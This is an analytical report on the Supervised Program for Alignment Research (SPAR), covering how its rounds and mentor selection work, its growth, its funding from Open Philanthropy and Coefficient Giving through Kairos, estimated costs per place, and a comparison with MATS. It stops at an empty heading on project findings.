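# Funding of SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research

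## How SPAR works and how it has grown since 2023

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a part-time, remote program that pairs people who want to research the risks of advanced AI with experienced researchers for three-month projects. Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend, but SPAR's projects now also cover AI policy, security and biosecurity. Students at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the first round in spring 2023 without any funding. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that now runs SPAR and several other programs, has since announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to fund all its work for two years. SPAR has no campus and doesn't pay its mentees, so it is less clear what donations pay for than it would be with a residential fellowship.

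### From proposal to Demo Day

A round begins when mentors propose projects they want help with. SPAR's staff vet the proposals and accept only those that fit into three months of part-time work and include a "theory of change", an account of how the results would help to prevent a catastrophe. They then publish a list of the accepted projects. For Spring 2026, according to the timetable in SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, mentors could propose projects from November 5 to December 5, and mentees could apply for them from December 17 to January 14. Decisions followed in the first week of February, and research ran from February 16 to May 16.

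People apply to particular projects, not to SPAR as a whole. They fill in one general form and then answer any questions each mentor has set. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), a mentee in the Fall 2025 round, describes applying to five projects, two of which had no questions of their own. The forms took eight hours, and there were two interviews of about half an hour each. SPAR did not ask for references.

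Each mentor alone chooses their mentees, deciding what to ask, whom to interview and how many people to take, and may take nobody. This process can go wrong. One applicant, yeedrag, was first rejected by all five projects, then heard from both interviewers, who were surprised and had apparently misunderstood how to register their choice. A conversation with Kairos resolved the problem.

It also makes the odds very uneven. In Fall 2025 the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. SPAR's *Advice for applying* puts the chance of landing at least one project in that round at 13% for people who applied to one or two, 20% for three to five, and 33% for six to ten, and recommends applying widely. The advice is sound, but each further application adds less. If each application had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in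 *n* applications would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Taking the middle of each band for *n* (1.5, 4 and 8) gives a *p* of roughly 9%, 5.4% and 4.9%. The first figure is presumably the highest because people who apply to only one or two projects choose those that suit them best.

Mentors spend two to ten hours a week on a project, and mentees spend five to twenty. A mentee therefore works 65 to 260 hours over a thirteen-week research period, which a student or someone with a job can fit around other commitments. Mentees must hand in regular written reports. On an older version of its website, SPAR listed a midterm and a final report, weekly team meetings, and a check-in with the mentor every week or two. SPAR also said there that organizers would contact anyone whose projects added up to more than 30 hours a week.

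The clearest difference between SPAR and MATS (2026) is that SPAR is unpaid. MATS is a nonprofit that runs a full-time, in-person research fellowship in the same field and pays its fellows a stipend. In a guide to careers in technical AI safety, Mikhail describes a sequence in which newcomers try for a first strong result in part-time, unpaid, online programs such as SPAR, perhaps over several rounds, before moving on to full-time fellowships.

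A round closes with Demo Day, a virtual conference at which mentees show posters and give short talks, with prizes for the best. The Spring 2025 Demo Day was open to the public and lasted four and a half hours. It added a career fair where mentees could talk to possible employers and other programs, including the model evaluation organization METR, the interpretability company Goodfire, and MATS (SPAR, 2025). Seven months later the program had grown to more than 90 projects, according to *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025). Many mentors and mentees keep working together after the round ends until they have a paper.

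### Who has run it

The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) took SPAR's name and much of its material from Stanford AI Alignment's Supervised Program in Alignment Research. According to the organizers' account of the first round, SPAR (2023), they started the program because university groups that tried to run research projects kept running short of organizers and of researchers willing to supervise. A central program with applicants from many universities could pool both.

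Twelve researchers submitted projects, from organizations including Anthropic, Redwood Research and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. One organizer had expected three to five. Preparation began about a month before the semester, and one person did most of the work. The organizers decided not to apply for funding after hearing that similar student programs had failed to get any, but they could offer Berkeley students research credits through their faculty advisor, the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They left the projects alone during the semester, which saved time but meant that they could not tell which ones were going off track. The reports that SPAR now requires help organizers identify such projects.

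From fall 2023, student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford ran SPAR together. According to Sett's announcement, they took applications in two waves to suit different university calendars, and the first wave had 18 projects, most of them in alignment. The same three groups organized the next round. SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* lists a mentee deadline of February 14, 2024 for that round and an end date no earlier than May 15. By that summer, a small team outside the student groups had taken over, and the program had opened to people who were not at university (SPAR, 2024).

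*Introducing Kairos* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2024) presented Kairos on October 25, 2024 as a new field-building organization, meaning one that brings people into AI safety research and trains them rather than doing the research itself. Kairos described SPAR as "on its fifth iteration" at the time. Four rounds had come before, so a fifth was probably under way that autumn. Kairos ran its first SPAR round in Spring 2025.

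SPAR is the largest of Kairos's programs. Another, the Pathfinder Fellowship, gives money and mentoring to people who organize AI safety groups at universities. The Generator Residency, run jointly with the research center Constellation, is for generalists who start and run projects instead of doing research. The Global Challenges Project, which Kairos took over in 2026, holds short in-person workshops for people considering careers in AI safety or biosecurity. Kairos said in a 2026 job advertisement that it had trained more than 1,000 people across all its programs in just under two years. The three SPAR rounds from Spring 2025 to Spring 2026 would account for about 870 of them if few mentees took part twice.

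### How large the rounds are

The figures below are for SPAR alone. A blank cell means that no figure is available.

| Round | Dates | Projects | Mentors | Applicants | Mentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Spring semester | about 12 | 12 | 96 | 38 |
| Fall 2023 | Fall, in two waves | 18 in the first wave | | | |
| Spring 2024 | February to mid-May or later | | | | |
| Summer 2024 | June 14 – September 10 | | | | |
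| Spring 2025 | February 10 – May 17 | 46 | | | over 160 |
| Fall 2025 | September 15 – December 20 | 80 to 90 | | about 1,500 (probably) | 309 |
| Spring 2026 | February 16 – May 16 | 137 | | about 2,400 | over 400 |
| Fall 2026 | | | | about 6,000 | over 500 (expected) |

SPAR had 46 projects open when it called for Spring 2025 mentees. The count of 309 mentees across 55 countries comes from Kairos's profile of its programs. The figure of 1,500 is less certain, because it comes from a comment in which SPAR's staff corrected someone else's number without naming the round. Fall 2025 fits well, since 309 out of 1,500 is 21%, close to the acceptance rate of around 18% that yeedrag gives for that round.

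Kairos's figures of 2,400 and 6,000 "applications" probably count people rather than separate applications to projects. If the 1,500 for Fall 2025 had been project applications, with two or three from each person, more than 40% of the people applying would have been accepted, but the published acceptance rates for that round range from 13% to 33%. Kairos presumably counted the later rounds the same way.

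On that reading, SPAR accepted about 40% of applicants in Spring 2023, 17% in Spring 2026, and about 8% in Fall 2026 if it took 500. These rates measure how crowded each round was, but they are a poor guide to how good the accepted mentees are. Kairos reports that many of the new applications seem weaker, and that the number of strong ones has also risen, but more slowly. Between the two 2026 rounds, the number of applicants grew by a factor of 2.5 and the number of places by perhaps a quarter. If the number of strong applicants grew by less than a quarter, a strong applicant's chances would have improved even though the overall rate halved. Kairos gives no count of strong applicants, so it is unclear whether this happened.

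The initial acceptance rate of 40% also needs careful interpretation, because mentors in the first round saw the Berkeley applicants before anyone else and accepted 17 of the 34, compared with 21 of the 62 from outside. Comparisons between programs depend heavily on whom each one counts as an applicant. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a comment from inside MATS, gives the acceptance rate for its Summer 2025 fellowship as 4.3% of those who entered the first stage, but about 7% of those who completed every stage. An 8% rate at SPAR would look close to that of MATS, but the two programs draw on different people. Mikhail estimates that the median person accepted to a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference, or something equivalent, whereas SPAR requires no research experience and many of its mentees have none.

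Kairos also writes that SPAR has "quintupled in size since we adopted it", in the same sentence as the 500 expected mentees. The table does not support this if the starting point is Spring 2025, the first round under Kairos. Going from 160 to 500 mentees is a little more than a tripling, and a fivefold increase would need 800. The statement is correct if the starting point is a round of about 100 mentees. The last round before Kairos took over could well have been that size, but there is no published count for any 2024 round. The 500 may also be too low. Before the Fall 2025 round, SPAR (2025) expected to accept over 200 mentees, and it took 309.

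Team size has hardly changed. Projects had about three mentees each in Spring 2023, three and a half in Spring 2025, between three and four in Fall 2025 and about three in Spring 2026. SPAR has grown by adding projects, and at three mentees per project, 500 mentees would need about 165 projects. Applicants are plentiful, so the number of places depends on how many researchers SPAR can persuade to supervise and how many mentees each will take.

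### The mentors

SPAR deliberately set a lower bar for mentors than MATS from the start. The organizers of the first round thought that graduate students and some MATS scholars with a good project would supervise undergraduates well, and that the freedom to choose their own mentees might also attract more senior people. SPAR still takes a similar approach, requiring mentors to have research experience in AI safety or biosecurity equal to that of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS scholar. Senior graduate students, postdocs, faculty and professionals at a lab may propose any project within SPAR's subjects. Junior graduate students and MATS scholars have to stay close to research they already do, and SPAR accepts undergraduates as mentors only in exceptional cases.

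In its call for Spring 2026 mentees, SPAR lists mentors' employers including Google DeepMind, the policy institute RAND, the UK AI Security Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American Enterprise Institute, and universities such as Cambridge, Harvard and MIT. These employers do not necessarily back the projects. In SPAR's catalog of the 137 projects, a RAND researcher's entries carry a note that the mentorship is in a personal capacity and that RAND does not endorse the work, and a number of other mentors are listed only as independent. Aaron Scher of MIRI offered at least three projects, all on how countries could check that others were keeping to an agreement on AI, while some projects had two, three or four mentors.

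SPAR's projects cover a much wider range of subjects than in the first round, when most called for strong experience in deep learning or reinforcement learning. By Fall 2025, more than 30 of the roughly 80 projects dealt with policy. The Spring 2026 catalog includes a project on whether an eavesdropper could work out what a language model is writing from the radio signals, power use or sound of the chips it runs on, and another on whether AI systems should have economic rights. A third involves looking for patterns in four rounds of survey data on what AI experts expect.

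SPAR added biosecurity projects in the same round. They need not be about AI, but their results must have some prospect of helping to prevent or prepare for biological attacks that AI makes easier. Because everyone works remotely, SPAR does not normally accept laboratory work, which leaves computing and policy. Katherine Stansifer of SecureBio, for example, proposed a prototype that would search genetic sequence data for engineered viruses with little resemblance to natural ones, to give early warning of a pandemic. Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio wanted mentees to study controls on goods such as explosives and the ingredients of illegal drugs, and to use those controls to judge whether screening orders for synthetic DNA is likely to work.

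## Who has funded SPAR, and with how much

Nearly all the traceable funding for SPAR or Kairos comes from one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Its funds come mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who started the foundation Good Ventures. Only one of its published grants names SPAR, and that grant is now listed at $13,300. The larger sums went to Kairos, which has not said how much of that money it spent on SPAR.

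### Before Kairos

The Berkeley students who ran the first round in spring 2023 did not ask anyone for money. As a result, they could not immediately reimburse people for the computing their projects used, according to SPAR. The student group held a weekend retreat in Berkeley with Stanford AI Alignment that semester, so it probably had some money for other purposes.

No public record shows who funded the Fall 2023 and Spring 2024 rounds, or whether anyone did. The costs may have been very small. Student groups at three universities organized the rounds, and SPAR's *For Mentors* offered researchers publicity, administrative help and a managed application process in return for as little as one hour a week.

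The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, was one possible source of funding at the time. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund paid out about $5.4 million in 141 grants over those eleven months. None of the few grants they describe in detail went to SPAR. However, 25 grantees asked for anonymity and another 13 asked the fund not to report on them publicly, so a small grant to SPAR remains possible.

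Open Philanthropy made its first known grant to SPAR in August 2024, when the summer round advertised in *Announcing SPAR Summer 2024!* (Lauren M, 2024) was more than half over. Most of the money was therefore probably meant for later rounds.

### The published grants

The table lists every grant of known amount to SPAR or Kairos. All of them came from Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving.

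| Date | Amount | Recipient | Stated purpose | For SPAR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $189,350, later changed to $13,300 | SPAR | Matching aspiring researchers with mentors | Yes |
| October 2024 | $886,285 | Kairos Project | Advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship for AI safety groups | Not mentioned |
| June 2025 | $195,000 | Kairos | General support | Not mentioned |
| 2026 | $50 million over two years | Kairos | Growth of Kairos and new projects | In part; share unknown |

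Open Philanthropy first published the SPAR grant at $189,350. Good Ventures lists it with the same description at $13,300, 93% less. Neither explains the difference. The amount probably changed in 2025, when Open Philanthropy was revising other entries. A note on Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* dates a change in that grant's amount to April 2025, and Longterm Wiki's *Kainomyx — Antimalarial Drug (2025)* reproduces a similar note from September 2025 about an investment in a malaria drug. A revised amount is therefore not in itself a sign that something went wrong.

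The most likely explanation is the move to Kairos, which Covarrubias and Topaz announced about two months after the grant. If the old team had received or spent only $13,300 by then, Open Philanthropy could have canceled the rest and supported the program through Kairos instead. This is inferred from the dates, and neither organization has confirmed it.

The October 2024 grant appears to have been for Kairos's work with AI safety groups, not a replacement for the canceled money. Good Ventures describes the $886,285 as paying for "targeted advising, workshops, residencies, and mentorship programs for AI safety groups". Kairos had just taken over a second program, the Fieldbuilder Support Program, which paired organizers of university groups with mentors, and it later ran workshops for them in the San Francisco Bay Area. SPAR's mentees apply as individuals and do research, and no published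 evidence shows that any of this grant was for SPAR. Some of it may still have helped SPAR indirectly, for example by paying the salaries of people who worked on both programs.

The June 2025 grant almost certainly went to the same Kairos, though there are two reasons for doubt. Good Ventures describes the recipient as an organization that works by "conducting research, building infrastructure, and developing expertise", which is an odd description of a field-building organization. The grant also came under Open Philanthropy's budget for risks from advanced AI, whereas the two earlier ones came under its budget for building up the field. However, Longterm Wiki's *Kairos — General Support*, a record in a secondary database of grants, gives the recipient as "Kairos Project", the name on the October 2024 grant. Kairos uses that name in its profile on a nonprofit jobs site, where it lists SPAR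 among its programs. The wording of the grant also matches the mission statement in Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*, to "help society navigate the transition to transformative AI".

The $195,000 was for general support, so Kairos could spend it on SPAR. It would have covered only about one to two years' salary for a full-time job that Kairos advertised that autumn at $90,000 to $150,000 a year.

### What carried SPAR through 2025

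The two published grants to Kairos total $1,081,285, but in October 2025 Kairos said it was distributing more than $1.4 million in grants to university groups. The published grants would fall over $300,000 short of that amount even if none of the money went to staff or SPAR.

Some of the missing money was probably Open Philanthropy's as well. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its funding program for university groups and handed most of the AI safety groups over to Kairos, citing Kairos's "strong team" and record of supporting organizers. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) promised that groups would get about as much as before, and explained that groups without a legal entity would receive money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that would hold it on their behalf. A grant to that nonprofit would not appear under Kairos's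 name. Kairos may also have been counting money it had promised but not yet paid out, since it still gave the figure as $1.4 million in a 2026 job advertisement.

None of this identifies the money that paid for SPAR's Spring 2025, Fall 2025 and Spring 2026 rounds. This could be because of how the funder publishes its grants. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, entries usually appear within a few months, some combine several similar grants, and a few grants never appear because publicity could harm the recipient. A late or combined entry seems more likely than a withheld grant, because SPAR is not a particularly sensitive program. Kairos's tax returns would help by showing its total income, although the public copies normally leave out donors' names.

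### The $50 million commitment

Kairos announced the commitment in late summer 2026, no later than early September. It averages $25 million a year, and its total is about 46 times that of the two earlier published grants to Kairos combined. Kairos calls it one of the largest commitments Coefficient Giving has made to AI safety field-building. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* records a two-year, $23.6 million grant to MATS in May 2025, less than half as much, even though MATS pays stipends.

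The comparison is little help in estimating SPAR's budget, because the $50 million is for all of Kairos and must also pay for workshops, university groups, an incubator for new organizations, a shared database of job candidates, and a team for short-term projects. The announcement gives no breakdown. The commitment does not appear to be in Coefficient Giving's database yet, so Kairos is the only public source for the amount and the term.

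Kairos thanks Coefficient Giving's capacity building team, and in particular Asya Bergal, one of its members. The team is responsible for field-building across what Coefficient Giving considers global catastrophic risks, chiefly those from AI and engineered pandemics. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund for this work and lists Eli Rose, the director of capacity building, as the fund's team. The fund has given more than $400 million in over 250 grants. If the Kairos money comes from this fund, it equals up to an eighth of all the fund had given before.

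Kairos gives several reasons for wanting to grow so fast. The most important is that it now expects participants to start doing useful work sooner. It used to worry that people early in their careers would need one to three years, which would be too late if very powerful AI arrived soon. It now estimates five to nine months for its most promising participants, and thinks this is mainly because people feel more urgency. Some have dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs to work on AI safety.

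This estimate covers only SPAR's "most promising" participants, meaning roughly the top tenth as judged by Kairos itself. Staff are also likely to see someone who moves into the field unusually fast as promising, so selecting this group may explain part of the change. A typical mentee could take much longer. Kairos accepts this focus because it believes a small number of people do most of the good, which would make the top tenth matter more than the average.

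Its other reasons are a surge of applicants, greater confidence in its ability to carry out large projects, and more available money. It had also concluded that the field now had a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers. This is a reason to expand Kairos, but if anything it weakens the case for putting the new money into SPAR, which mainly trains researchers.

### Where else the money could come from

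There is little sign of other funders. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants made from April 2025 to June 2026 by experts the platform gives budgets to, and none went to SPAR or Kairos. The list does include similar organizations. Four of the experts gave a total of $115,000 to Apart Research, which also trains people for AI safety research, after it appealed for urgent help because its funding was about to end in June 2025. That was one of the largest totals on the list, but it would cover less than two days of spending at $25 million a year.

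The larger funders are few. The mid-2026 *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, roughly 70% of the total for all the funders it lists, and expected it to give $1 billion in 2026. Apart from Coefficient Giving, only four funders expected to give more than $25 million in total that year:

| Funder | Expected AI safety giving in 2026 |
|---|---|
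| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million |

These estimates are rough and may count some money twice where one funder gives through another. Still, the Survival and Flourishing Fund would have to spend more than four-fifths of its expected budget to replace what Kairos now gets each year. The OpenAI Foundation could easily afford it, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its funding would create a conflict of interest for a program that trains people to study the risks of products like OpenAI's. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, so it could bring Kairos new backers without paying for everything itself.

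Some of the smaller funds also depend on the same source. Moskovitz is among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a fund started in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund said in its 2024 report that it had been distancing itself from Open Philanthropy since August 2023 to increase the diversity of views and the independence of both funders and grantees. In the same report, it thanked donors for filling a matching offer in which Open Philanthropy added two dollars for every dollar they gave.

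### Depending on one funder

SPAR has become more vulnerable to losing Coefficient Giving's support as the program has grown. In 2023 it could survive on volunteers and a faculty advisor. It now expects more than 500 mentees a round and is hiring research managers, so it can't easily go back to that. The grant's two-year term gives Kairos time to plan, but unless Kairos finds other donors before 2028, it will have to negotiate the next grant with a single organization and close programs if that organization refuses.

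The two organizations have close ties beyond funding. When Kairos was hiring in October 2025, it listed Open Philanthropy among the places SPAR's mentors came from and told applicants they would work alongside people from there. *Head of SPAR*, a 2026 job advertisement from Kairos, also tells applicants they would work with people from Coefficient Giving, but doesn't make clear whether these colleagues are former employees. Mentees could also find jobs at Coefficient Giving, which had about 70 people working on AI safety in mid-2026 and was hiring for policy jobs in Washington. Kairos credits the funder with "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans.

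There is a good case for a funder working this closely with SPAR. A grantmaker who has supervised a SPAR project has seen what mentees can do in three months and where the organizers fall short, which is hard to learn from a grant report. The funder can then support a promising program sooner and with more confidence. Coefficient Giving needs this kind of knowledge because it usually finds its grants through its own research instead of waiting for applications. It also works closely with MATS, another of its large grantees. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement in which the funder's staff teach fellows how to make grants.

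The main risk is that nobody outside Kairos and Coefficient Giving checks the funder's judgment. If Coefficient Giving helped to design the strategy, its staff have some stake in finding that it worked, and Kairos has reason to keep any doubts to itself. One reader of the announcement thought Kairos was taking on too many new directions and overestimating how clear the criteria for success would be in each. If there had been several independent funders, at least one might have asked for those criteria before paying. SPAR's staff also vet each project's theory of change, and what they find convincing may come to resemble what the funder already believes. A good test of this would be how they treat a project arguing that Coefficient Giving's priorities are wrong.

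There is no public evidence that the funder has influenced the choice of projects or mentees. Mentors pick their own mentees and come from many organizations, which limits how much any one of them could influence those choices. A second large donor would still help, even if it paid only a fifth of the budget, because it would have its own reasons to ask what SPAR achieves and would not have helped write the plan.

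## What the money pays for and what a place costs

Kairos does not appear to have published a budget for SPAR alone, but the main costs can be estimated from its job advertisements, the limit on its project grants and the hours that participants work, which are all public. SPAR seems to have been very cheap to run until 2026, mostly because mentors and mentees worked for free, and it seems about to become more expensive.

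### Staff

When Kairos advertised for its third employee in spring 2025, SPAR had over 150 mentees and 40 mentors. Kairos still had three people in January 2026, after the Fall 2025 round, which had 309 mentees. If each of the three earned $150,000 a year, the most Kairos was then offering a generalist, and spent half the year working only on SPAR, salaries for that round would have come to about $730 per mentee. The true figure was probably lower, because they also ran other programs, including support for university groups.

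In autumn 2025, Kairos also offered a part-time contractor $25 to $45 an hour for at least seven hours a week to run workshops, help organize Demo Day and meet participants one-on-one. At the minimum hours, that comes to about $2,300 to $4,100 for a thirteen-week round.

By about September 2026, Kairos had 12 people, and it was aiming for 18 by the end of the year. Its advertised pay had risen too:

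| Advertised | Job | Base salary |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Third employee, all programs | $80,000–$130,000 |
| October 2025 | Generalist, all programs | $90,000–$150,000 |
| 2026 | Head of SPAR | $170,000–$230,000 |
| June 2026 | SPAR research manager | $130,000–$190,000 |
| Late summer 2026 | Generalists, apparently including a SPAR research manager | $105,000–$145,000, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area |

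Kairos has since hired a new head of SPAR. At the rates in the middle of the table, base salaries for that person and two research managers would total $430,000 to $610,000 a year. If benefits and payroll taxes add 30%, the total is $560,000 to $790,000, or $560 to $790 per mentee if SPAR takes 1,000 a year. Three full-time staff of its own would therefore cost SPAR about as much per mentee as the upper estimate for 2025.

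Unless Kairos grows far beyond its 18 people, salaries can't account for most of the $50 million it has raised for all its work. Even if all 18 earned $270,000, the most Kairos advertises for senior staff in the Bay Area, their base pay would total $4.9 million a year, less than a fifth of the average annual funding.

### Project grants and Demo Day

Research expenses are probably the largest of SPAR's other costs. In its call for Spring 2026 mentors, SPAR offered projects grants of up to $30,000 for expenses such as computing and paid access to AI models. SPAR offered this kind of support before the new money. In *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship* (2025), it promised mentors funding for computing in the Spring 2025 round.

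Grants for SPAR's Spring 2026 round could have cost at most about $4.1 million, if all 137 projects in the catalog had received the full $30,000. Actual spending was almost certainly much lower. Some projects need hardly any computing, such as Anemone Franz's study of how governments oversee laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Others may never have started, because mentors can reject every applicant. That maximum is also nearly four times the total of the published grants to Kairos before the 2026 commitment. If half the projects had drawn $5,000 each, the cost would have been about $340,000.

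Demo Day costs little by comparison. SPAR doesn't have to hire a venue, and it reported on its Spring 2026 website that the previous year's prizes totaled $7,000. A research manager on the lowest advertised salary would earn that in about three weeks. SPAR also holds some in-person meetups but has not published their cost.

### The work that SPAR doesn't pay for

The roughly 400 mentees in the Spring 2026 round each gave 65 to 260 unpaid hours, for a total of 26,000 to 104,000, or about what 13 to 52 full-time employees work in a year. The roughly 130 mentors each gave two to ten hours a week, which adds another 3,400 to 17,000 hours.

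Mentors also save SPAR's staff a lot of time by choosing mentees. Spending five minutes on each of the 249 applications to the most popular Fall 2025 project would have taken almost 21 hours, before any interviews. For each new project, staff still have to vet the proposal, advertise it and handle the administration, but the mentor does most of the selection and supervision. Adding a mentee to an existing project costs even less, because the mentee needs no stipend, desk or housing, and the $30,000 limit applies to the whole project, however many people work on it.

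In 2025, Kairos described its strategy as choosing programs that can "scale flexibly in response to public interest", and gave SPAR as one of its two examples. The approach works because mentors get research help and may find future colleagues. A mentor who supervises three mentees for two hours a week can get 15 hours of help from them, and one who gives ten hours can get up to 60.

Paying mentors for their hours in Spring 2026 at a SPAR research manager's rate, roughly $65 to $95 an hour, would have cost between $220,000 and $1.6 million, or $550 to $4,000 per mentee. That may be several times what Kairos spent on its own staff for the round. Senior researchers at AI companies would cost more.

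### The change in spending in 2026

Kairos now says that SPAR should still use staff time efficiently but "stop optimizing for keeping variable costs (such as compute) low". Projects could therefore get more computing, and SPAR will hire research managers to help newer mentors and follow up with mentees. According to Kairos' *SPAR Research Manager*, these managers are meant to check in with mentors, help them define their projects, talk briefly with mentees one on one, and step in when midterm feedback shows a problem.

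SPAR needs more mentors to grow, and spending more on support would let it take on less experienced ones without leaving their mentees to struggle. Kairos had also fallen behind on staffing, and wrote in its advertisement for a head of SPAR that the program had "outgrown the bandwidth currently available to it".

Research managers would still have little time for each mentee. One manager working 40 hours a week has 520 hours in a thirteen-week round, or about one hour for each of 500 mentees, and some of that time has to go to supporting mentors, holding monthly events and helping with Demo Day. Three managers would have about three hours per mentee. They could find projects in trouble, but mentors would still do most of the teaching.

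Kairos was also considering bigger changes. Its advertisement for the head of SPAR mentions stipends for mentors, mentees or both, and a third round each year, but leaves the decision largely to whoever took the job. Kairos has not announced a decision on either. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed mentoring in Fall 2026 as "Volunteer", so it was apparently still unpaid. There was probably no third round in 2026, since SPAR said in January that the spring round was likely to be the only one until the fall.

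Stipends would change SPAR's finances far more than research managers would. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* advertises a full-time remote program that pays $12,000 for eight weeks, or $37.50 an hour for a 40-hour week. At that rate, a SPAR mentee would get $2,400 to $9,800 per round, depending on their hours. Paying 1,000 mentees a year would cost $2.4 million to $9.8 million, or 10% to 39% of Kairos's average annual funding. Stipends would help people who can't afford to give up paid work, but they would also make each additional mentee expensive, ending the cheap growth Kairos has relied on.

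### What a place might cost

Kairos has not published the share of its money that goes to SPAR. The table shows what a place would cost if SPAR used 10%, 20% or 40% of $25 million a year and took 1,000 mentees over two rounds. The top and bottom rows are rough bounds for illustration. Kairos may not spend the money evenly over the two years.

| Assumed share of Kairos's funding | SPAR's annual spending | Cost per place |
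|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.5 million | $2,500 |
| 20% | $5 million | $5,000 |
| 40% | $10 million | $10,000 |

SPAR would find it hard to spend 40% without stipends. With about three mentees per project, 1,000 mentees would need about 333 projects, and giving every project the maximum grant would cost $10 million. Few projects are likely to need the maximum, so the true cost is probably closer to the bottom of the range. At a 10% share, SPAR could pay for the three staff described above and have about $1.7 million to $1.9 million left. That would be enough for grants averaging $5,000 to $6,000 per project, before paying for events and SPAR's share of Kairos's general costs.

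Even $2,500 could be too high. The head of SPAR and two managers account for less than $800 of it, and the rest depends on how much funding projects request. These figures are also program-wide averages. Adding one mentee to an existing project could cost SPAR a few hundred dollars or less if the project didn't request a larger grant.

### Comparison with MATS

The latest published cost of each additional MATS fellow is $40,800, a figure Ryan Kidd gave on behalf of MATS while raising money for its 2026 programs. This is 4 to 16 times SPAR's cost per place, but MATS provides much more. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, and twelve weeks of housing and office space. If Kidd's estimate assumed similar amounts, the stipend and computing make up about two-thirds of it. In autumn 2026, MATS also covered meals and travel and gave fellows a dedicated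 research manager.

The hours differ too. A MATS fellow working 40 hours a week for twelve weeks does 480 hours of research, at a cost of $85 an hour. For SPAR, the cost per hour depends on how long a mentee works:

| Cost of a SPAR place | At 5 hours a week | At 12.5 hours a week | At 20 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $38 an hour | $15 an hour | $10 an hour |
| $5,000 | $77 an hour | $31 an hour | $19 an hour |
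| $10,000 | $154 an hour | $62 an hour | $38 an hour |

SPAR is probably also cheaper per hour than MATS, but by less than the cost per place suggests. If a place costs $5,000 and the mentee works 12.5 hours a week, SPAR spends about a third as much per hour as MATS. Much of this gap exists because SPAR doesn't pay its mentees. Without its stipend, MATS would cost about $54 an hour, which is less than SPAR would cost if a place were $10,000 and the mentee worked 12.5 hours a week.

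Kidd's figure is also a marginal cost, so it leaves out much of what MATS would spend anyway, while the SPAR figures are averages. Dividing MATS's two-year, $23.6 million grant from 2025 among 400 fellows gives $59,000 each, though some of that money may have gone to extensions and MATS may have had other income. Computing costs have probably risen as well. According to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), MATS offers $2,000 a week for computing in its Winter 2027 program, twice the summer 2026 rate. Over twelve weeks, the increase would add $12,000 per fellow.

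An hour at SPAR and an hour at MATS differ in value because MATS fellows can concentrate on one project and usually start with more experience. A fair comparison would also include what participants go on to do.

### Whether Kairos is growing too fast

Going from three people to 18 in a year would be difficult for any organization. One reader of the funding announcement warned Kairos about growing too quickly and told it to be ready to fire people afterwards, or its leaders might no longer know how to steer it. The reader who thought Kairos was taking on too many new directions also worried about it spreading itself thin, but admitted knowing little about its internal structure. Kairos doesn't appear to have replied to either.

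Kairos's plans address some of these concerns. It is giving its main programs their own teams, creating an operations team and spending more on governance. It also says it is willing to abandon projects if its assumptions prove wrong. But six of its ten open jobs were to lead a program or team, which means that many of the managers who are supposed to keep the organization under control would be new.

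The warnings apply less to SPAR than to Kairos's newer projects. SPAR already had too few staff for its size, so hiring for it fixes an existing problem, while the incubator isn't due to start until early 2027. Only one of the ten jobs was specifically for SPAR. The greater danger for SPAR may be that Kairos's founders have less time for it while they set up everything else, so the new head of SPAR is an especially important hire.

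If larger computing grants don't lead to better research, SPAR can cut them in the next round. Permanent staff are harder to cut, and mentees who have come to expect a stipend might not go back to working for free. It would be safer for SPAR to start with larger computing grants and a few research managers, and to try stipends on a few projects before offering them to everyone.

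## Research and careers credited to SPAR

Whether a place at SPAR is worth its cost depends on the research that mentees produce and the work they do afterwards. Kairos has made claims about both but published little of the supporting data. The papers are easier to check than the careers because authors usually name the programs and funders that supported their work.

### SPAR's claims about its papers

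On its Spring 2026 website, SPAR says that ICML and NeurIPS, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, have accepted its research and that TIME has covered it. It also says that most projects lead to "published papers or preprints with mentee co-authors". A preprint is a paper posted online without peer review, so a project can count toward that majority even if no journal or conference has accepted its paper.

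That last claim is plausible but hard to verify. The two 2025 rounds had about 130 projects between them, so SPAR would need more than 65 papers from that year alone. The website lists only a selection of SPAR's research. The claim about TIME is also hard to check because it doesn't specify the article or the project.

Another claim conflicts with conference dates. In its notice for the Demo Day on May 11, 2025, SPAR (2025) said that projects from that spring's round had already won hackathons and been accepted at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. But the main NeurIPS conference took submissions until May 15 that year and announced decisions in September, and ICML's deadline had passed in January, before the round began. SPAR may have edited the notice later, or counted projects that continued older work.

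### What some of the projects found

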